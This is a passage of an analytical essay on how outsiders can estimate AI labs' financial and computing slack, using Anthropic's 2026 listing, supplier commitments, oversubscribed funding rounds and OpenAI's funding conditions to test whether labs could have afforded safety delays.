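Some suppliers will lend Anthropic part of what it owes them. Under a March 2026 deal, it can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which cites Fortune. The interest rate is normally 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. The notes are potential slack, but a long delay could lower revenue and make the loan more expensive just when Anthropic needed it. Anthropic also has bank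 credit lines. At the end of September, these lines, its cash and its short-term investments totaled $146.6 billion, so the lines were worth about $15 billion.

### Counting the same computers twice

Subtracting the $70.7 billion due within a year from Anthropic's $132 billion leaves about $61 billion. This estimate is low because it counts the bills for the computers but not the revenue they generate. Subtracting a year's cash burn as well would count payments for the same computers twice, because burn already includes payments to cloud suppliers.

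A fairer estimate includes both sides:

cash after a year = cash now + payments from customers − promised payments − other running costs

Suppose that Anthropic's revenue had stopped growing after September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, which makes $68 billion over a year. Operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). Computing and infrastructure took 58% of revenue, or about $9.8 billion. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations. That leaves other running costs of about $5.7 billion a quarter, or $23 billion a year. In billions of dollars, the estimate is then

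132 + 68 − 71 − 23 = 106

Even without the stock market listing, Anthropic would have had about $106 billion left after a year with no growth, or about $38 billion after a year with no revenue. These rough figures assume that it buys no more computing than it has already promised to buy and that its other costs stay the same. But a delay of a few months would threaten the company's survival only if it did far more damage than a year without growth.

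Anthropic's financial position is worse over several years because its bills grow. Its five largest computing deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered all the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If revenue stayed at $68 billion and other costs at $23 billion, Anthropic would lose about $58 billion a year. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. Digitec calculates that revenue would total about $200 billion over the next four quarters if the third quarter's growth rate of 47% continued, but it thinks growth will probably keep slowing.

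Outsiders can also overestimate how much revenue Anthropic gets from its computing. In the second quarter it took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing, up from $0.40 in early 2025, but that fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter. Another $10 billion of computing would not necessarily bring in another $20 billion or so. Most of the computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most about 27% served customers, so spending affects revenue indirectly and slowly.

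If the disputed alternative is a delay, the lab would also lose some of the revenue in the calculation. The outsider can subtract that loss from the expected revenue or include it in the price of restraint, but should not count it twice.

### Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic raised $79.4 billion from the public by selling 956.4 million shares at $83 each, above its initial price range, according to Asianet Newsable. Business partners including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Adding both to the $132 billion Anthropic had at the end of September gives about $237 billion, not counting fees or anything it earned or spent between then and the sales. The widely reported total of $107.3 billion for the two sales is about $2 billion more than Anthropic received because it includes shares the founders sold for themselves.

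By the same calculation, Anthropic would now have about $211 billion left after a year of flat revenue, or about $143 billion after a year with no revenue. After the listing, Anthropic could no longer plausibly claim that delaying a model by a few months would make it run out of money. It could still claim that a delay would lose customers for good, and over several years that would make its commitments much harder to pay.

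Anthropic has said that going public could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding, according to UA.News. So far, much of its financing has come from companies that also sell it chips and computing, and some of them attach conditions to their money. With $237 billion, Anthropic depends less on new loans from its suppliers, but its existing contracts with them stay in force.

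### When the lab made the promise

A commitment constrains only the decisions a lab makes after signing it. To assess a critic's claim that Anthropic could have refused a deal in January 2026, an outsider should subtract only the spending the company had promised by then. Using the November total would make the company look far more constrained than it was.

Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, according to Hindustan Times. It signed its SpaceX agreements between May and October 2026. A wrong date can therefore completely change an estimate of its slack. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which also relays Fortune, reports $417 billion of agreements at the end of December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the $55 billion, even if the larger figure includes leases.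 InterCapital also dates large deals with Google and Broadcom to April 2026. An outsider who relied on the $417 billion would excuse a January decision by pointing to contracts that Anthropic may not have signed until spring.

Signing a large contract is also a decision, and an outsider can test whether the lab had to sign. Anthropic told investors that access to computing power is becoming the main limit on AI development. It usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term contracts. This is reasonable evidence that buying late is expensive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needed to promise $900.9 billion rather than half as much, or that it couldn't have insisted on more contracts with a 90-day exit.

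Suppose that in 2028 a lab says it has to release a model because it owes $100 billion that year. That may be true. But if the lab signed the contracts in 2026 knowing that they would make a long pause unaffordable, it chose to give up the option of pausing. Critics should then criticize the decision to sign, and ask what slack the lab had in 2026.

OpenAI is harder to judge in this way. In November 2025 the Financial Times counted $1.4 trillion of obligations for computing power over eight years, according to Inc. Russia. Partners such as SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had done much of the borrowing to build the data centers. OpenAI had little debt of its own, but it could still have large obligations because the partners expect its payments to cover their loans. OpenAI later forecast $856 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030, which includes spending it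 could still cancel. Without a public list of contracts and exit terms, an outsider can't tell how much of that spending is already committed.

### Which figures to trust

The accounts a company files with a regulator are the best source for its past finances, because independent auditors check the annual figures and the company can face legal action over false statements. Figures for part of a year, which include most of Anthropic's numbers for 2026, usually aren't fully audited, but they are still better than anything available for OpenAI.

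A supplier's filing can sometimes show part of a private lab's finances. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced some of Anthropic's funding through Amazon's quarterly report, which listed $8 billion of convertible notes and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Outsiders could use the same method on companies that sell computing to OpenAI, though they would see only one contract at a time.

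Statements that a company makes outside its filings rank next. Executives know the real numbers, but they can choose a flattering measure. "Annualized revenue", for example, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, while another report put the figure at $70 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. OpenAI's actual revenue for the quarter was about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year at that rate. The two labs' figures are also harder to compare because the labs have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

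Leaks are weaker evidence than company statements because the reader usually can't see the document or learn why someone shared it. Some leaks are accurate. Before Anthropic filed its third-quarter results, press reports put its revenue at $16.8 billion, and the filed figure was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Readers can't yet check leaks about OpenAI this way. When several outlets repeat one leak, as they did with the $45 billion figure for OpenAI's burn, they add no evidence.

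Forecasts are the weakest evidence of how much money a lab will have. Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), and then made $974 million. In July, Brookhart, Huang and Patel forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (2026), but Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million. That loss included a $2 billion charge for a donation. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the forecast may have been nearly right about the underlying business.

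An old forecast can still be the best evidence of what executives believed when they made a decision. In early 2026, OpenAI's executives expected to burn $25 billion that year and didn't know the figure would reach $45 billion. If they turned down money or delayed a model then, they thought they had more financial room than they turned out to have. If they said then that they couldn't afford to wait, an outsider should test that claim against the $25 billion forecast.

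## Oversubscribed funding rounds

Outsiders often judge a lab's potential slack, the money it could still raise, from reports that a funding round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors ordered more shares than were on offer. The oversubscription multiple is the orders divided by the offer. Orders usually aren't promises to pay, which weakens the argument that a lab whose round was seven times oversubscribed could have lost six of every seven dollars of orders and still raised all the money it asked for.

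### How investors place orders

In a public offering, investment banks collect orders through bookbuilding. *Bookbuilding* (Cornelli and Goldreich, 2002) describes the process using a large European bank's records of 63 share sales between 1995 and 1999. The bank announces a price range, and institutions such as pension funds and hedge funds send in bids over about two weeks. In a "strike bid", the investor offers to buy a set number of shares, or spend a set amount of money, at whatever price the bank finally sets. A "limit bid" names the highest price the investor will pay. A "step bid" combines several limits, for example two million shares at $70 but only one million at $80.

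Investors can change or cancel their bids until the book closes. The bank then adds the bids into a demand curve and, with the company, chooses a price below the one at which demand would equal supply. Some investors will then get fewer shares than they ordered, and the bank has a large say in which ones. The multiple is

oversubscription multiple = orders that stand at the stated price ÷ shares offered

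If the bank raises the price, limit bids below the new price drop out, so the bank's choice of price partly determines the oversubscription multiple. If the company offers more shares, the multiple falls even though no investor has changed their bid.

In a private round, which has no order book of this kind, the company negotiates a price and terms with one or more lead investors, others commit money on those terms, and the money arrives at one or more closings. In late October 2026, for example, OpenAI was negotiating with the investment firm Coatue to co-lead a round and expected commitments from investors by the end of the following week, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*. Investors owe nothing while they are "in talks", but once they sign, they normally have to pay if the agreed conditions are met.

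A private round is usually called oversubscribed when investors offer more than the company said it wanted, an amount the company can choose. OpenAI's March 2026 round closed at $122 billion, above its $110 billion target, Verdict reports. But Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had together pledged exactly $110 billion in February, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI also accepted the extra $12 billion, so beating the target isn't evidence that it turned any money away.

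### Why investors order more than they want

Investors who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they want. Suppose investors want $100 billion of shares and a company offers $50 billion. If they order what they want, the multiple is 2 and each gets half of its order. Investors who foresee this will double their orders to $200 billion, so the multiple rises to 4 and each gets a quarter of its order. If they foresee that too, they will order $400 billion and the multiple will be 8, even though they still want only $100 billion of shares.

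As long as investors want more than the company is selling, they have a reason to keep inflating their orders. In practice, an investor who pads an order risks receiving all of it, and banks learn which clients exaggerate. But an outsider who sees orders for eight times the amount on offer still can't tell whether real demand was eight times that amount or twice.

After selling shares in Royal Mail, the national postal service, the British government commissioned a review of bookbuilding. The resulting report, *IPOs and Bookbuilding in Future HM Government Primary Share Disposals* (Myners, Challen and colleagues, 2014), describes orders as non-binding expressions of interest. It says that when demand is strong and the seller can't raise the price range, investors often inflate their orders, and the orders bunch at the top of the range. The seller then learns little about how much above the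 range investors would have paid. The review recommended rules for allocating shares that would discourage inflated orders.

Banks that can see the whole order book give the oversubscription multiple limited weight when they set the price. Among the 37 IPOs that Cornelli and Goldreich studied, the average multiple was 9.1, the median was 4.5 and the highest was 62. The average price in limit and step bids explained 81.5% of the variation in where the final price fell relative to the initial range, while the multiple alone explained 37.5%. If the range was $50 to $60, a $1 rise in the average limit price raised the final price by about $1, but total demand had to grow by at least 68% to have the same effect. Press reports usually give outsiders the multiple but not the limit prices.

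The oversubscription multiple did contain some information. Shares in more heavily oversubscribed listings rose more on their first day of trading, so the banks had not fully allowed for the demand. But only orders from large and frequent bidders predicted those gains. On average, 56% of demand arrived in the last three days, and Cornelli and Goldreich found that only these late orders were significantly linked to the final price. A multiple leaked in the first days of a sale therefore describes the less informative orders.

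These results come from one bank in the 1990s, and banks differ. For *Quid Pro Quo?* (2017), Jenkinson, Jones and Suntheim used the British financial regulator's powers to get the order books of 220 listings that raised $160 billion. Banks gave slightly more shares to investors who named a price limit, but the size of this reward varied by bank, and some gave none. Most banks also favored clients who paid them well for other services. Relative to their bids, the quarter of investors who generated the most revenue for the bank received about 60% more shares than investors who generated none. Two funds that want the same number of shares may therefore have reason to place orders of very different sizes, so an outsider can't correct for padding by applying one discount to the whole book.

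The people who leak a multiple often benefit from it. A report of heavy demand makes hesitant investors worry about missing out and encourages others to pad their orders. Cornelli and Goldreich mention that the bank they studied sometimes promoted a sale in the press by citing the large bids it had received. Leaks of weak demand can also be self-interested, because an investor who is still negotiating wants a lower price.

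### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic and its founders began marketing 825 million shares on November 10, 2026, at $70 to $78 each, or up to $64.4 billion. Orders reached about twice the shares on offer by the end of the first day and six times by the end of the third, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s $64 billion IPO already six times oversubscribed*, which relays Reuters. Before the price was final, Gulf News' *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer* reported orders for close to seven times the shares. On November 18 the sellers raised the offer to 980 million shares and set the price at $83, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That was 19% more shares than planned, at a price 6% above the top of the range.

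The final order book supports several oversubscription multiples. In *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*, Hughes cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said that institutions ordered well over $500 billion of shares and individuals another $115 billion to $120 billion. The table uses the low end of these figures.

| Orders counted | Shares counted | Multiple |
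|---|---|---|
| All, $615 billion | Original offer, $64.4 billion | About 9.5 |
| All, $615 billion | Final offer, $81.3 billion | About 7.6 |
| All, $615 billion | Final offer plus the banks' extra shares, $93.5 billion | About 6.6 |
| Institutions only, $500 billion | Final offer, $81.3 billion | About 6.1 |

The "extra shares" are an over-allotment option, or green shoe, which lets the banks sell up to 15% more than the main offer. The banks used it in full. This brought Anthropic about $12.2 billion, which raises its estimated cash after the listing from about $237 billion to about $249 billion.

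Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, calls the orders nonbinding and padded, so even the lowest multiple in the table is less impressive than it would be if they were firm. Bankers had warned that existing backers would get priority and that some buyers would receive less than they expected, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed*. That warning gave investors a reason to ask for more. Some investors were also offering to pass on part of their expected shares to others for a fee. If those others had also placed orders, the order book included the same demand twice.

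The orders also applied only at certain prices. Months earlier, people had discussed a value of $2 trillion for Anthropic. In early November, potential buyers were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Anthropic then set a target of about $1.4 trillion, and the final price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and other shares it had yet to issue. Some companies start with a low price so that demand will push it up. Orders for seven times the available shares at $78 don't show that investors would have bought the whole offering at about $111, the price per share that would have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion.

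Some buyers did briefly pay that much. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The next day they fell almost 15% at one point, to near the $83 offer price, before closing down 8.5% at about $89.

That fall is a rough test of how firm the orders were. The sale had left more than $500 billion of orders unfilled at $83. If most of that demand had been firm, investors who missed out should have rushed to buy as the price dropped toward $83. Some probably did, since the shares recovered before the close. But Hindustan Times' *The blame game has begun over Anthropic’s turbulent trading debut* reports that some current and former employees could sell about 300 million shares immediately. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, or roughly 5% of the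 unfilled orders, yet people familiar with the sale blamed them for part of the fall. That is hard to reconcile with hundreds of billions of dollars waiting to buy at $83. The test isn't conclusive, though, because shut-out investors may have needed more than a day to act.

To estimate how much more Anthropic could have raised, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies new listings, compares the offer price with the first day's closing price. On that measure, Anthropic and its founders gave up about $14 billion on the public offering and roughly $20 billion in total, including a private sale of shares and the over-allotment, according to *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* (Tully, 2026). Using the second day's closing price cuts the total to about $8.5 billion. Either figure suggests that Anthropic had potential slack left when it finished selling, but far less than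 the unfilled orders imply.

The number of investors who received no shares is stronger evidence of excess demand than the oversubscription multiple, because funds can inflate the multiple by padding their orders, but padding doesn't increase the number of bidders. About 1,200 institutions placed orders, and more than half received nothing. In June, when the rocket company SpaceX held the previous record listing, only about a third of bidders received nothing, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic "Super IPO"* (2026). Partial allocations are harder to interpret. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, reportedly asked for about $10 billion and received about half, which may have been all it wanted.

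Anthropic told some banks to put no more than four bankers on its IPO, asked some of their senior staff not to work with rival AI companies for six months, and paid no fee on the over-allotment shares, according to The Korea Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). Bankers complained in private but complied. They had little reason to give up money and future business unless they believed that Anthropic could easily sell its shares without them.

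The private sale is weaker evidence because the buyers may have been investing partly to protect their own sales to Anthropic. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and all seven supply Anthropic with chips or computing. If Anthropic had refused a supplier's contract, that supplier might not have bought any shares.

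### OpenAI's autumn round

OpenAI was trying to raise much less money at the same time and had trouble getting it. In September 2026 it wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By October 23 it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and it later cut the amount to between $15 billion and $20 billion. By November 6 the first investors, including Coatue and T. Rowe Price, had paid in about $11 billion, and Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI expected the rest within weeks. After Anthropic's listing, OpenAI was still struggling to fill the round and had given investors more time, according to Sky News Arabia's *OpenAI faces difficulty closing a $20 billion funding round*, which relays a Financial Times report based on six people.

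Nobody reported an oversubscription multiple for this round, but in some ways an outsider can learn more from it than from Anthropic's. Investors paid $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, but they didn't provide $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, and apparently not at $1.25 trillion either. These are points on a demand curve, based on what investors did or didn't pay. Anthropic's order book doesn't show where demand would have run out.

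OpenAI could still have tried a lower price. Its new valuation was about 47% above March's $852 billion, so $20 billion would buy only about 1.6% of the company. At roughly the March valuation, $30 billion would have bought about 3.5%. Whether investors would have bought at that price is unknown. A lower price would also have meant giving up more of the company, and it might have alarmed existing shareholders. But if OpenAI's executives had said that autumn that investors wouldn't fund them, an outsider could fairly have asked what valuation those investors had turned down.

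Bloomberg's reporting linked the smaller round to a general loss of enthusiasm for AI, as investors worried about spending on data centers and about new limits on building them after the US midterm elections. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic raised far more in the same climate. OpenAI's finances were worse, with an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, including share-based pay, against Anthropic's $567 million. Its investors were also buying shares they couldn't readily sell, in a company that had just postponed its listing until 2027. These differences don't settle whether OpenAI's safety pauses frightened investors, but outsiders still shouldn't use one lab's popularity to estimate how much another could raise.

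### Money that depends on a condition

The announced size of a round can include a conditional tranche, which is money that an investor will pay only if something specified happens.

In 2025 OpenAI announced a $40 billion round, with $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank and $10 billion from others. Investors would pay $10 billion at first and the remaining $30 billion by the end of the year. But NBC Los Angeles reported that the round could shrink by up to $10 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure as a for-profit company by December 31. OpenAI, which capped its investors' profits at the time, later became a public benefit corporation.

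Whether an outsider should count that $10 billion as slack depends on the decision in dispute. If critics say that OpenAI could have refused to restructure, the $10 billion is part of what refusing could have cost. If they say that OpenAI could have delayed a model that year, the money is potential slack, as long as the delay wouldn't have held up the restructuring. The other $30 billion didn't depend on restructuring, so OpenAI couldn't say that refusing would have cost it the whole round.

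OpenAI had agreed to the condition, as a lab agrees to a long supply contract, so it had helped create any pressure to restructure. But it couldn't fully control the outcome, because Microsoft and California's attorney general had to approve the plan, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was challenging it in court.

A larger condition came with the $122 billion round of March 2026. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depended on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, whose headline is in Singapore dollars. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The conditional money was 29% of the announced round and about two-fifths of the roughly $85 billion that OpenAI hadn't yet received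 at the end of March. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the deal would give the company "a lot of flexibility", but the $35 billion could add little to that until OpenAI met one of the conditions.

When OpenAI postponed its listing, it also postponed this $35 billion payment, unless it could meet the AGI condition first. The cost was probably much less than $35 billion, because OpenAI still expected to list in 2027. If the postponement reduced the chance of ever receiving the payment from 90% to 80%, for example, the expected loss would be $3.5 billion plus the cost of waiting. But even a short postponement could matter a great deal if OpenAI needed the $35 billion to pay bills in early 2027. An outsider would need to know the contract's deadline and its definition of AGI to estimate the cost more accurately.

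The postponement also weakens any claim by OpenAI's executives that the condition left them no choice, since they delayed the listing even though it meant accepting a later payment.

### What an outsider can infer

The best sign of potential slack in a funding round is demand that the lab turned away at the final terms, because by then the lab has chosen how much to sell and at what price, and investors have seen both. Anthropic's listing meets this standard, since Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares and still gave no shares to hundreds of institutions. OpenAI's March round doesn't, because there is no report that OpenAI turned anyone away. Its autumn round doesn't either, because it was not fully subscribed.

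An oversubscribed round is particularly useful evidence against the claim that a lab had to accept a certain investor. If other investors were willing to pay the same price and got nothing, the lab could probably have replaced the disputed investor. This matters for Anthropic's dealings with Gulf investors in 2025. The argument is much weaker when the investor also supplies chips, since a pension fund can replace Nvidia's money but not its hardware.

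Outsiders estimating how much more a company could have raised should discount its unfilled orders heavily. If only 5% of the roughly $520 billion that Anthropic left unfilled was firm, it could have raised another $26 billion. That could pay for a long delay to a single model, but it would cover only about 3% of $900.9 billion in commitments. The 5% is illustrative, because no study offers a reliable discount for a sale of this size. Oversubscription multiples can also mislead when outsiders compare sales. A company that is 20 times oversubscribed on a $500 million offer has turned away $9.5 billion of orders, less than 2% of what Anthropic turned away at a much lower multiple.

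Anthropic's investors knew that Dario Amodei had called in September for AI companies to slow down, so they had accepted some risk of slower releases. But they might have offered less money if he had announced a six-month delay to the next Claude model.

Evidence of demand also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI beat a $110 billion target in March but was struggling to raise $20 billion in November. SpaceX sold shares at $135 in June, and the price then passed $200, fell to about $108, and was back near $135 by mid-November. An outsider judging a decision should therefore look for a round that closed within a few months of the decision and check whether markets moved in between. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, their price is a more current measure of demand, but the price in trades of a few million shares can be well above what investors would pay for another $50 billion of them.

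## Spare computing capacity

In the same month that Anthropic raised $79.4 billion from the public, it was telling investors that it didn't have enough computing capacity for its customers. To test a lab's claim that it lacked the capacity for longer safety tests, an outsider therefore needs an estimate of its spare capacity, which is the chips it controls minus those it needs to serve customers and run its planned research:

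spare capacity = usable chips − chips needed to serve customers − chips needed for planned research

A lab's spare computing capacity depends on how much research it plans, which is largely its own decision. Suppose a lab has a million chips, needs 300,000 to serve customers and plans research that would occupy the other 700,000, so it has no spare capacity. Critics who say it should have run more safety tests mean that it should have used chips assigned to other research, which are recoverable slack. They are disputing whether all the planned research was necessary, and labs rarely describe their plans in enough detail for an outsider to judge.

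Labs have little reason to leave expensive chips idle on purpose, so spare capacity mostly comes from bad timing. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't control when its capacity arrives or when customers want it. If the chips come late, it can't serve everyone, but it ends up paying for idle machines when demand is late.

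### Contracted, installed and usable chips

Labs often announce computing deals in gigawatts, the electrical power the data centers will be able to draw, but much of that capacity doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's deal with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts, but the target for the end of 2026 was nearly 1 gigawatt, according to Converge Digest. Anthropic's prospectus gave December 2026 as the date for full delivery of its SpaceX capacity, Hindustan Times (2026) reports. A critic who counted these contracts in full would include chips Anthropic couldn't have used in the summer.

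Gigawatts are also a poor measure of computing power, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The research organization Epoch AI measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s on about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and 1.74 million on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The equivalent per gigawatt therefore rose from roughly 500,000 H100s to 900,000.

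Chips that a supplier has sold may not be running yet. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of them were working by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Sometimes no building is ready for the chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, complained that he didn't have "warm shells to plug into", meaning data centers with power and cooling ready for chips, in a remark that the investor Tunguz quotes.

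H100 equivalents describe peak speed, and labs get much less than that in practice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that companies use 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed in the main stage of training. Research experiments waste more, because chips wait between runs and jobs fail. An outsider shouldn't count this lost speed as spare capacity, since a lab can't use the idle moments of an experiment to serve customers.

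### Signs that an outsider can see

Usage limits, which cap how much a customer can use a model in a given period, are the most visible sign of a shortage. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into limits and outages. Companies usually raise prices when goods are short, but an expert interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* said AI companies preferred limits so that everybody could use their products.

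Labs may also have commercial reasons for limiting use. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) links the tighter limits to a move toward charging customers by usage, which makes a company's revenue more predictable before it sells shares. A lab with plenty of chips might tighten its limits for the same reason. If a lab loosens its limits when new chips arrive, that suggests a shortage was the cause. Anthropic doubled the limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, when it announced a large new supply of chips in May 2026, according to AnIntent's *Anthropic Leases All of SpaceX's Colossus 1 to Ease Claude Capacity Crunch*. The timing fits a real shortage, though AnIntent is a minor site.

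Emergency purchases are better evidence of a shortage, because a lab wouldn't normally pay a premium for chips while it had suitable ones sitting idle. OpenAI made such purchases in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. They show that capacity was short relative to each lab's plans, but also that somebody still had capacity to sell.

Some labs' spending figures show how they divide computing between research and customers. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and about $2 billion on serving customers. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI also spread a reported research cost over two years, guessing that OpenAI accounted for it that way. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI found a roughly even split in 2025.

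Epoch AI has also derived 2025 figures for Anthropic from reports by The Information. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to work out a split for the first half of 2026.

| Lab and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion (74%) | About $1.8 billion (26%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About $4.1 billion (60%) | About $2.7 billion (40%) |
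| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion (66%) | $2.4 billion (27%) for paying customers, up to $0.6 billion (7%) for free access |

Ordinary accounts are a poor substitute for these breakdowns. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's 2025 accounts show $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue. Research and development is 72% of the two combined, but that is not a reliable measure of research's share of computing, because research and development covers more than computing. Only $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, then OpenAI's main cloud supplier.

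A lab that uses a large share of its computing capacity for research has many chips it might be able to reassign. The size of that share doesn't show which experiments the lab could have postponed, or whether some of the "research" was the safety testing that critics wanted more of.

Outsiders can also estimate a lab's total capacity from power figures, satellite images and suppliers' accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 842,000 to 1,717,000. If a tenth of that capacity had been spare, it would have amounted to about 119,000 H100s, much less than the interval's width of 875,000. The uncertainty is larger for Google DeepMind because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the lab, cloud customers and its other products. These estimates are useful for comparing labs, but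 they are far too coarse to detect spare capacity, and they don't measure demand.

### Anthropic's shortage in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity to narrow the gap. If it used all of that capacity within the quarter, the purchase made up about half of its $9.9 billion computing and infrastructure bill.

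The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives figures that help estimate the cost of the shortage. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes items such as the donation charge, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. If the expensive chips caused the whole decline in margin, they reduced profit by about $0.7 billion (4% of $17 billion), which equals about half a percent of Anthropic's cash. Anthropic expected to buy more short-term capacity soon.

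These purchases weaken any claim that Anthropic had no way to get chips for extra safety tests that summer. It could turn cash into computing capacity within months, at a premium it could easily afford. However, having bought $5 billion of capacity doesn't mean it could have bought $10 billion. Epoch AI found that hourly prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year by May, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. But it also estimates that the five labs with the most computing capacity used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so Anthropic could bid for capacity that other companies were using.

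Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 147% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. A shortage of computing capacity is only one possible reason. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation. thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) adds that large customers were steering staff toward in-house tools, and that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had grown tenfold since early August.

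A company about to sell shares would rather blame a slowdown on a lack of chips than on a lack of customers. However, it faces legal action if its prospectus is false, and its $5 billion of spending was consistent with what it said. Demand could have grown more slowly than before and still exceeded supply. Most likely, the shortage was real but doesn't explain all of the slowdown.

The shortage also depended on how much computing Anthropic reserved for research. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on computing for paying customers grew 2.3-fold, from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion, while its spending on computing for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold, from $1.2 billion to at least $5.93 billion. Training, research and internal use therefore made up about 71% of this spending in the first half of 2026, although customers were running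 into limits.

Anthropic treats its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them. It may have had good reasons to favor research, since better models bring in customers and can be cheaper to run. But moving a tenth of the research and internal computing to customers in the first half of 2026 would have raised serving capacity by about a quarter. When Anthropic says it lacks capacity, it means it can't do everything it wants to do, which doesn't imply that it lacks capacity for one more task, such as an extra month of testing.

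### Do SpaceX's rented chips show a surplus?

A lab that rents chips to a competitor would seem to have more than it needs. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI unit, which develops the Grok models. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) puts it at more than 300 megawatts and about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts these as equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what it estimates the unit was using at the end of 2025.

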